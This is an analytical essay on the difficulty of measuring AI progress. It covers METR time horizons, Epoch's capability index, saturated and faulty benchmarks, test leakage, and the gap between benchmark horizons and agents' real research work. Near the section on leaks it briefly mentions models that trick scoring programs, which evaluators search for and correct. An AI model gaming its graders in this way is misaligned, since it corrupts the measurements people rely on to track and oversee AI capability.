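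All of these results depend on the units. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that nobody has a scale for AI capability on which one extra unit always means the same improvement. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as one from 20 to 30. On an exam, by contrast, a student with 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one with 4 out of 10, but not 50% better.

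An interval scale has equal steps, while an ordinal scale only ranks things. Any claim that progress is speeding up or slowing down compares the size of two gains, so it needs an interval scale. Lewis thinks benchmarks can rank models fairly well, but that the same gain in score could reflect a larger gain in real capability in some parts of the range than in others.

Suppose five models come out a year apart, each with four times the time horizon of the one before. With β set to 1, METR's formula gives each model's chance of completing a one-minute task as h/(h + 1), where h is its time horizon in minutes.

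| Year | Horizon in minutes | Doublings since year 1 | Success on one-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 94.1% |
| 4 | 64 | 6 | 98.5% |
| 5 | 256 | 8 | 99.6% |
| Yearly gains | 3, 12, 48, 192 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 30, 14.1, 4.4, 1.1 |

Progress accelerates when measured in minutes, stays steady in doublings and nearly stops in success rates. All three columns describe the same five models, and anyone can calculate one column from another. Writers could therefore use the same results to report a take-off, a steady trend or a plateau.

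Success on one-minute tasks is a bad measure because the test is too easy for later models, but that doesn't help to choose between minutes and doublings. Lewis thinks minutes exaggerate progress. He points out that the horizon went from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, that one update would have been a larger advance than all AI progress up to Claude Opus 4.5.

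He suggests that the exponential growth may come from how long harder tasks take people, not from how AI improves. The time a person needs seems to multiply with each step up in difficulty. A child may need weeks with a textbook to work out what a mathematics student does in minutes, but few people would say that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. If human time grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves steadily will have a time horizon that grows exponentially. On that view, doublings measure progress better than minutes do, and the steady line on METR's logarithmic chart is the better guide.

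### How new tests could have produced the break in 2024

The ECI has this problem too, although Epoch AI built it so that equal steps would be equally impressive. The size of its steps depends on σ, the S-shaped curve that converts capability into benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. A different curve would give different steps, and the data give little basis for choosing between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a clipped straight line in place of σ, and the two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores.

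Lewis considers the choice of σ a fairly small problem, since the overall picture stays much the same. He is more worried that the tests have changed along with the models. In 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, researchers published many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the subjects in which reasoning models do best. If the new tests separate reasoning models more sharply than the old tests separated their predecessors, the same improvement in capability produces a larger change in scores.

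The ECI formula tries to allow for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, α. Taking the log-odds of a score, ln(score/(1 − score)), turns the formula into

log-odds = α(C − D)

so a gain in capability raises the log-odds by α times the gain. The danger is that the fit gets α wrong. Suppose models gain 8 points a year throughout, and the new tests are really three times as steep as the old ones, but the fit estimates them as only 1.5 times as steep. Measured in units of the old slope, the log-odds rise by 3 × 8 = 24 a year. Dividing by the estimated 1.5 gives 16 points a year. The index would then show progress doubling in 2024 when nothing about the models had changed.

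Models with scores on both old and new tests reduce this error because they link the two parts of the scale, but there are few of them. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the index, and most models have scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

He found that the estimated slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones on average, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that pulls all the slopes towards zero. This is what you would expect if his explanation were right. But it doesn't show how much of the break is false, because these figures include only the change that the fit attributed to the tests, not any that it may have wrongly attributed to the models.

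METR's time horizon could have the same flaw. About a quarter of its tasks are single short actions in software, and most of the rest are longer jobs. A longer job is roughly a chain of short actions that all have to succeed. If a model's success rate on each action rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of ten rises from 35% to 60%. In log-odds, the gain on the chain is about 1.4 times the gain on a single action, so longer jobs show a larger difference between models.

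A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore seem to speed up once it had mastered the short actions and started on the longer jobs. Lewis finds that scores on METR's tasks did begin to rise faster at around 25%, where the short actions end and the longer jobs begin. He also mentions an odd result that supports this. Changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%. This happens because METR fits a single slope to both kinds of task, so removing the failures on short ones makes the curve steeper, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

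The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it looks. Both may have sped up because, in Lewis's words, people "start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models". WeirdML also fits his explanation, because it is a single test with a low slope and so involves no switch from an easy, shallow test to a hard, steep one.

### How strong the objection is

Lewis calls his evidence against the acceleration far from conclusive, since the slopes would look the same if the new tests really were sharper and the formula had corrected for it properly. Saturation could also explain the slopes. Most models in the index are recent and score close to 100% on the old tests, which makes the slopes of those tests hard to estimate accurately.

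Epoch AI and Lewis can both explain WeirdML's straight line, so it doesn't show which of them is right. A better test would give models from 2022 to 2026 the same large set of questions, with similar slopes at every level of difficulty. If the break disappeared, Lewis would be right about its cause. If it remained, his explanation would be less plausible, although he would still say that doing well on test questions isn't the same as being capable.

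The people who make these measures may mostly agree with him; one commenter under Lewis's post wrote that basically everyone who works on them does. The dispute is more about what to do next. Another commenter compared the problem to engineering, where people list the outcomes they need and the things they can measure, then check whether the measurements predict the outcomes. A scale doesn't have to be the true one for that purpose.

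This is a good defence of Epoch AI's test, which was about prediction. In 2026, the steeper line will forecast the ECI six months ahead better than the global one, whatever an ECI point means. The objection applies when people conclude that AI improved faster because ECI scores rose faster. That conclusion needs a separate argument, because in Epoch AI's own figures the same change in 2024 was an acceleration of 90% on one scale and 40% on the other.

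This does not mean that all scales are equally good. Lewis accepts that people can often rank large differences, even without units. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, it is reasonable to think that the 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a larger advance than the 3-point gain from Grok 4 to GPT-5. Such comparisons become difficult when the two gains are similar in size, as they usually are in arguments about a slowdown.

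Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure, because a dollar of revenue means something outside the test. But revenue depends on prices, habits and competition as well as on capability, and its trends are no easier to extend. A commenter noted that Anthropic's revenue trend, if it continued, would bring the company's revenue level with the rest of the world's output in about three years.

### Claims that don't depend on the scale

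Some claims about AI progress stay true or false on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. In the example with five models, suppose a sixth comes out in year 6 with a horizon of 256 minutes. Its success rate on one-minute tasks is 99.6%, and it is 8 doublings above the first model. No column shows a gain over the fifth model, and changing the scale can't create one if the order stays the same.

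| Claim | Does it survive a change of scale? |
|---|---|
| There has been no gain since a stated date | Yes |
| This model is better than that one | Yes |
| No model will pass a named score by a named date | Yes |
| One company is six months behind another | Yes, because it compares dates |
| Progress has slowed down or sped up | No |
| This year's gain was smaller than last year's | No |
| Growth is exponential, or is levelling off | No |

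The claim of a total stall is therefore the easiest kind of plateau claim to judge. Part of the paper by Ge and colleagues is just as easy to judge. Their curve implied that no model would reach a horizon much above 200 minutes, which was false on any scale. Their title denies that growth is exponential, which is a claim about the horizon measured in minutes.

Two companies' rates of progress can also be compared if they cover the same part of the scale. OpenAI went from 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 with o1 in December 2024, 21 months later. Anthropic went from 126.6 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 143.1 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 15 months later. Since the two ranges are nearly the same, Anthropic's progress would still be faster if the scale were stretched. However, Anthropic started later and could learn from what others had done.

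Unlike a change of scale, a different mix of questions can change the order of the models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, led on mathematics but not on software. Models may therefore stall on one index while improving on another, so even claims that hold after a change of scale need to be tied to a named test.

### Whose trend is it?

The lead passes from company to company, and this alone can make progress at the frontier seem to speed up. Suppose one company's best model scores 150 and gains 12 points a year, while a rival's scores 146 and gains 20. The rival takes the lead after six months. From then on the record rises by 20 points a year instead of 12, although neither company has changed its pace. If every company improves at a constant rate, the record's growth can speed up but can't slow down.

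The same thing happens with revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even though both companies stayed on roughly steady trends.

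In November 2026 nostalgebraist used this kind of reasoning to question the usual account of the ECI, in which reasoning models sped up frontier progress in 2024 and AI agents that help with research sped it up again in late 2025. If each had doubled the pace, progress would have become four times as fast, but it didn't. Instead, OpenAI sped up once, in 2024, and Anthropic sped up once, in late 2025.

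Epoch AI's scores support this fairly well. The rates below come from the first and last model in each period, so they are rough.

| Company | Models | Period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | March 2022 to May 2024 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5.2 | September 2024 to December 2025 | 12.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 11.5 |
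| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | June 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2025 to November 2026 | 25 |

Anthropic's pace barely changed in 2024 and then about doubled. The last row combines two sets of scores, but the difference between Epoch AI's methods is much too small to explain the result. OpenAI's first rate depends on GPT-3.5, whose score is very uncertain.

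nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change shouldn't simply be large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. In that case it would be a single step up, with no reason to expect another. One difficulty is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and its pace didn't change much for another nine months. It may not have been training on a large enough scale until then, but outsiders can't see how much computing power it used.

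This argument also weighs against Lewis's. If new tests had caused the whole break in 2024, Anthropic's scores should have started rising faster along with OpenAI's, since the two companies' models take largely the same tests, but they didn't. Lewis could reply that the new tests suited reasoning models, which Anthropic didn't yet have, but then he would have to explain why Anthropic's pace stayed the same when it released one.

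### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked much more closely at the second speed-up, examining Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewing about fifteen employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment for such work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models.

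METR relied on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers models that the company hasn't released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
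| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR's overall judgement that progress was about twice as fast as before covers only clearly specified tasks. The range of estimates across analyses is wider than the confidence interval, especially at the low end, so uncertainty about how to analyse the scores mattered at least as much as the noise in them.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later gains look too large, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The public ECI gives a similar figure for the industry. The record score rose by about 21 points in the year to 11 November 2026, 1.4 times the earlier rate of 15 points a year. In the year to 1 September, it had risen by only 12.5 points. More than half of the year's gain came in the last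 ten weeks, so an analyst whose data ended in the summer would have found no acceleration.

The estimated speed-up also depends on the starting date. When Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in April, it estimated how much progress on the AECI had sped up. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress was 1.86 times as fast as before. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later, it was 4.28 times as fast. The second estimate rested on about two months of data and one exceptional model, and such a short period can exaggerate a speed-up as easily as a stall.

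That exceptional model could also mean that Anthropic made one jump by training a larger kind of model and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks this reading was defensible based on the public models alone, but not after METR included the unreleased ones, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 if the new slope started ten weeks later. So there may have been both a jump and a faster pace, with the jump responsible for some of the 1.9. dprkay adds that the pattern could be noise, and that indices like these may tend to produce straight lines because people write new benchmarks in response to new models.

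### What caused it, and what outsiders can check

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, while other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Nostalgebraist's explanation of how the speed-up began could therefore still be right. One Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's report prefers an explanation that doesn't involve AI's help, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

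These gaps are the main weakness of the public report, and they cover most of METR's best evidence. According to METR, Anthropic justified them by saying that the information could help other developers. Readers can examine the AECI scores but must trust METR for much of the rest. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Epoch AI found the same limit in its own measures.

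Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster methods would have to improve for the overall rate of progress to double. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computation and better methods, and only the methods sped up. If each had supplied half of the progress, methods would now have to improve three times as fast as before (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If methods had supplied two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

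Research also needs computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that output grows with the square root of labour multiplied by this computing power. To get two to three times the output from the same computers, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten times because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is surprisingly close, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

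The calculation assumes that gaining twice as many AECI points a year means twice the growth in effective computation, which is right only if every point takes the same multiple of computation. If points at the top of the scale take a smaller multiple, perhaps because of sharper tests, researchers may have sped up much less than tenfold. Davidson (2026) similarly says in *Updates from METR report* that part of the speed-up may have come from progress getting easier.

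More data should help to separate the explanations. If Anthropic's change came from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning late, its scores should continue along the new, steeper line. If AI is speeding up research and better AI speeds it up more, the line should keep getting steeper, and OpenAI's should too, since its researchers also use AI agents. OpenAI's scores showed little sign of this up to the autumn of 2026. Some forecasters revised their timelines before more data came in. Within a week of METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027.

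The exact size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic reaches it if AI's help makes capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Whether progress is "twice as fast" depends on the scale used to measure it. Even on the AECI alone, METR's alternative analyses give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the same models could fall on either side of the threshold.

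## Tests that ran out of hard questions in 2026

A chart of AI progress can go flat because the test behind it has run out of questions that the best models fail. This happened to METR's task suite in 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart in May, it included a notice that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". METR added no later models to that chart, so someone who looked at it in October could have concluded that progress stopped in the spring.

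The suite was unlikely to last long. One of its designers explains in a note for METR that the organisation mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. The note predates the chart's last additions, and it says that tasks longer than two hours were already scarce.

### Why the last few failures matter so much

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. If the curve's steepness is known, the best estimate is the horizon at which the expected number of failures equals the actual number.

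Take an invented suite of 60 tasks, ten each at 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes (the longest is about 17 hours). With β set to 1, roughly its value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with horizon h fails a task of length t with probability t/(h + t). So

expected failures = 10 × Σ t/(h + t)

where the sum runs over the six lengths. Solving for h gives these estimates:

| Tasks failed | Share solved | Estimated horizon |
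|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58% | 1.1 hours |
| 24 | 60% | 1.3 hours |
| 8 | 87% | 16 hours |
| 7 | 88% | 20 hours |
| 3 | 95% | 63 hours |
| 2 | 97% | 100 hours |
| 1 | 98% | 214 hours |
| 0 | 100% | No upper limit |

Solving one more task raises the estimated horizon by about 16% for a model that fails 25 tasks, by 60% for one that fails three, and by more than 100% for one that fails two. A model that fails three tasks on average could easily fail one or five through luck alone, which would put its estimated horizon anywhere from 33 to 214 hours.

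As failures fall from eight to one, the time horizon grows 13-fold, but the share of tasks solved rises only from 87% to 98%, which could be mistaken for a stall. METR's actual scores began to show this pattern in 2025. The average score on its tasks rose nine points in seven months, from about 66% for o3 to 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, while the estimated horizon tripled.

METR's usual method is less stable than the example because it also estimates the slope of each model's curve from the same few failures. Nguyen and Fithian start from a version in which all models share one slope. This version predicted held-out results better than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures. Sharing a slope helps because the slope can then be estimated from the weaker models, which fail more often, but it can't make up for missing hard tasks.

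Running the same tasks more often doesn't help much either. METR already runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra runs would mostly repeat these results. The 228 tasks also belong to only 79 families, so many of them are related.

METR calculates its ranges by repeatedly drawing a random selection of tasks and refitting the curve. A draw that leaves out most of the tasks a model failed gives a very long horizon. This is why Claude Opus 4.6's range of 5.3 to 66 hours extends much further above its estimate of 12 hours than below it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* called the suite "nearly saturated" in March. Such a test can still show that a model is at least as good as some earlier one, but it is much worse at showing how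 far ahead the model is, or at ranking two models that both solve almost every task.

Broken tasks can even produce a perfectly flat line. If the scoring program for two tasks in the invented suite rejected every answer, even a perfect model would fail both and get an estimated horizon of 100 hours, the most any model could get. In a more extreme example from METR, if faulty tasks kept every score at or below 98%, the estimated horizon for 99% success would be zero for every model, however capable.

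### What METR uses now

In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In November, METR added much longer tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues note in the title of their update that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, or a little under five months at that rate. The old tasks couldn't have measured that gain reliably.

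Longer tasks restore the model failures required for the fit, but they make the human times less certain. Timing several professionals on a week-long task is slow and expensive, and even in the old suite 29% of tasks had no usable measured time. METR also leaves out attempts in which the person fails, because people often fail for reasons that have little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler finds that counting these attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. An equal increase for all models wouldn't matter much for the trend, but the increase does matter for anyone who takes "a working week" literally.

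METR now also reports a composite score, the METR Capability Index, and tests models on work that requires judgement. In one test, models tried to design new evaluations but produced nothing METR's staff found useful. In another, reported by Newsroom America, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests.

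Such tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but they can be too hard. If every design gets a zero, a model whose design almost worked scores the same as one whose design was nowhere near working. Repeated zeros are therefore poor evidence of a stall, as are repeated scores near 100%. Partial marks would help if the graders agree on them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, intended to stay difficult for AI. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Stanford HAI reports that the best score then rose 30 points in a year. In November 2026, Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 74.2% with tools. The use of tools makes the first and last scores not quite comparable, but reported scores have risen through most of the exam's range in less than two years.

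Scores started low partly because the makers discarded questions that leading models of the time could already answer. This keeps a test hard for a while, but it also tends to raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and the models used as a filter can answer 80% of the sound ones. Only 190 of the 950 sound questions survive, but nearly all of the 50 faulty ones do, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the test. Reviewers will catch some, but probably not all, because few people can check a specialist's answer.

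Wrong answer keys lower the highest score a perfect model could get. The table shows what Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% would mean if different shares of the exam's questions were faulty and the model got no marks on them.

| Faulty questions | Highest possible score | Share of sound questions answered correctly | Points still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 26 |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 16 |
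| 20% | 80% | 93% | 6 |
| 25% | 75% | 99% | 1 |

If the next model scored 77%, that would be a small step in the first row but would cover about half of the remaining distance in the third. In the fourth row, a model could reach 77% only by matching some of the incorrect answer keys, which would suggest that the answers had leaked.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026. With 1,000 questions, chance alone makes this score uncertain by about 3 points either way. The new version should measure high scores more accurately, but it started with much less room for improvement than the original did.

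### How many answer keys are wrong

The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI lists the share of invalid questions in nine widely used benchmarks, from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. If 42% of GSM8K questions were invalid, a perfect model could score only about 58%, and models passed that score years ago.

The figures probably describe something else. They come from Truong and colleagues, who used statistics to flag suspicious questions for experts to check, such as those that strong models fail and weak ones pass. The axis of the AI Index's chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that were faulty. But the chart also contains 9%, 23% and 31%, which can't be shares of 50 questions because those are always even percentages.

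The numbers make sense as counts, since 42 faulty questions out of 50 is 84%, the highest precision that the AI Index reports for the method. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so 42 faulty ones would be about 3% of the test. The real ceiling on scores would then be about 97%, or somewhat lower if the search missed some faulty questions. This would barely affect comparisons between weak models, but two models scoring 95% and 96% could both be nearly perfect on the sound questions.

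### Leaked questions and training to the test

A test can also show progress that isn't general. The simplest cause is a leak, in which a model's training text contains the test questions with their answers. If a model can really solve a share p of the questions and has memorised a random share m of them, it scores

p + m(1 − p)

A model that can solve half of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth, including half that it could have solved anyway, scores 60% instead of 50%. Leaks can also make progress appear to stall. Suppose the company removes the test from its training text, and its next model can solve 58% of the questions. The score falls by two points, even though the new model can solve eight percentage points more of the test without memorised answers.

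Outsiders have difficulty proving that test questions leaked into a model's training data. In 2025 critics said that Meta might have trained Llama 4 on test questions and that it had used specially tuned variants to raise its leaderboard ranking. Meta disputed this, according to Stanford HAI.

Choosing which variant to publish can inflate a score without any leak. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, companies may be able to try several variants before publishing one. If ten equally good variants have scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. In March 2026, only 22 points separated first place from fourth. The AI Index also cites evidence that training on Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from the Arena, though the improvement may not carry over to other uses.

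METR's suite has a similar weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the topics of its tasks are public, so a company can raise its models' measured time horizon by training on those topics, possibly without meaning to. The post's other complaint is that "14 prompts ruled AI discourse in 2025". METR concedes in its own note that the problem is wider, because companies can use anything a computer can grade as a reinforcement-learning exercise. Its tests would therefore overestimate real-world performance unless METR built more realistic exercises than the companies do.

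Training on a topic produces some real ability in it. A model trained on thousands of cybersecurity puzzles is probably better at solving them, but that gain isn't evidence of its ability in law or management.

### Checking a flat or rising line

A second test can distinguish between most of these faults, especially if it is harder than the first and its questions are private. Evaluators should run both tests on the same models, including some older ones.

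| Old public test | Harder private test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Rising | The old test is saturated or has faulty questions |
| Rising | Flat | Leaks or training to the old test, unless the new one is too hard for every model |
| Flat | Flat | A stall, unless the old test is saturated and the new one is too hard for every model |
| Rising | Rising | Real gains on this kind of task |

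Older models are hard to retest. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. That leaves few models for comparing the old scores with the new ones.

Private questions can still leak, so when METR tests models with downloadable weights, it looks for a hosting company that keeps no record of the tasks. METR also searches the results for cases where a model tricked the scoring program, and reviewers examine the suspicious ones before correcting the score. The AI Index describes a stricter proposal from Cheng and colleagues for supervised exams in which questions are replaced regularly and results are published after a delay. Outsiders can't find errors in a private test's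 answer key, so these tests need independent reviewers.

The best check for training to the test is work that nobody has trained for. Stanford HAI gives an example from 2025, when Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the top model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. A poor result like this shows that ability is uneven, but only repeated tests can show whether models are improving. Companies can also start training on clocks once the result is public, so a test of unfamiliar work needs new tasks each time.

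## Ramez Naam's comparison of test scores with work inside AI companies

The jobs that researchers give AI agents in an ordinary week are a more realistic test than most benchmarks, because nobody designed them to be easy to score. OpenAI and Google both published evidence about such jobs in the autumn of 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compares this evidence with the time horizons that people project from test scores, and argues that tests greatly overstate what AI can do at work.

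Naam isn't claiming that AI has stalled. Two months earlier, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) wrote that he expected "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". He doubted only that AI would soon improve itself explosively, and he added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. The blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, was agnostic about an explosion and thought AI was already superhuman in many respects. But a sceptic could use Naam's November figures to make a stronger claim, that test scores keep rising while usefulness doesn't.

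### The size of the gap

Naam looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. METR stopped updating its old chart in May, so he relies on projections that convert a model's ECI score into a time horizon. He also compares the companies' figures with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development.

| Projected horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's |
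|---|---|---|
| From the ECI scores of matching models | 33 | 41 |
| From the *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the ECI frontier on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

Dividing the last row's projection of 26.7 hours by 133 and by 177 gives the real-world horizons, about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The projections in the first row must then be between six and seven hours.

The first row is the fairest comparison. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 held the ECI record on 1 September, so the last row compares OpenAI's agents with a competitor's model. Critics told Naam that Anthropic might be far ahead, but that can't explain a 33-fold gap between projections and results for the same company's models.

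Errors in the conversion can't explain the whole gap either. Five ECI points once corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If a doubling now takes seven points, a time horizon projected 12.5 points beyond GPT-5's score is too long by a factor of 1.6. A systematic error in METR's human times could add the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated. Even if both errors counted against Naam, the gap would still be almost ninefold.

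### What each organisation counts

OpenAI's figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November. The company had explained an earlier version of its method on 6 September, in a report with the same main title. They differ from METR's measure in almost every respect:

| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed suite that METR assembled for testing | Whatever researchers ask agents to do |
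| Length | Mostly the measured times of skilled people | An estimate of how long a person would take |
| Success | Usually the verdict of a scoring program | The verdict of an AI classifier, leaving out uncertain cases |
| Human help | None | The November success rates exclude tasks that needed it |

The last row matters because OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes therefore cuts the success rate by more than half. Some interventions rescue a stuck agent, but a researcher may also step in to save time or because she has changed her mind, which nobody does in METR's tests.

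METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR times people who have the right skills but no special knowledge of the task, while OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the classifier's estimates are based on a colleague who already knows the code, it might label a job as one hour long that would take METR's testers three, and this difference alone would make OpenAI's horizon look three times shorter.

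Other differences reflect real weaknesses of AI. Test designers remove many of the obstacles that agents meet at work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), for example, agents tried to resolve real issues from public software projects. METR first built and tested a working environment for each issue, and it chose projects whose developers discuss everything in public. At a company, the agent may have to install the software itself, and it may need information from a message it can't see.

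Automatic graders also accept code that human reviewers would reject. METR (2026) asked project maintainers to review changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic grader, and they would have rejected many of them. METR didn't attribute this to a fundamental limit of the models, since agents might do better with feedback or better instructions. But it concluded that taking benchmark scores at face value may lead people to overestimate how useful agents are. Naam makes the same criticism of benchmarks generally, and he credits METR with working on the problem.

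An average across all kinds of research work also hides large differences between tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A company whose researchers delegated more of the monitoring tasks would appear to have better AI.

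Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published with the model's release, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Both findings fit Naam's general picture, but they describe the research process as a whole, so they neither confirm nor contradict a horizon of nine minutes.

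Together, these differences could explain a large part of the 33-fold gap, but nobody has measured how much. Naam is right that a six-hour horizon on a test doesn't mean a researcher can give an AI six-hour jobs and expect it to finish four out of five. But the figure of 33 depends too heavily on definitions to be given much weight.

### A short horizon can still grow quickly

A claim of a stall is about growth, and a horizon of 12 minutes could be doubling every month or not at all. EconoTimes gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished tasks without help:

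| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. This shows, without relying on any formula, that the length of task they could complete at the March success rate more than doubled within seven months.

Naam uses an 80% success rate, which is far above all four percentages, so extrapolating to it from these figures requires a formula. METR's formula works if we take the geometric mean of each range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as its task length. In March the odds of success were 23 to 77, or 0.30, on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones. Doubling the length halved the odds, which means that β was 1. In October the odds fell much less steeply, from 0.85 to 0.54, so β was 0.66.

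With these values, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16, which is close to Naam's 12 minutes and may explain why he found such slow growth. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, but a model that follows the flatter October curve still fails at quite a few short ones.

The 80% figure is very sensitive to small changes in the data, though. If March's success rate on the longer tasks had been 11% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have fallen by a quarter between March and October, and if it had been 15%, the horizon would have nearly tripled. OpenAI sorts tasks into several ranges of length, and including the shorter ones would make the estimate more stable.

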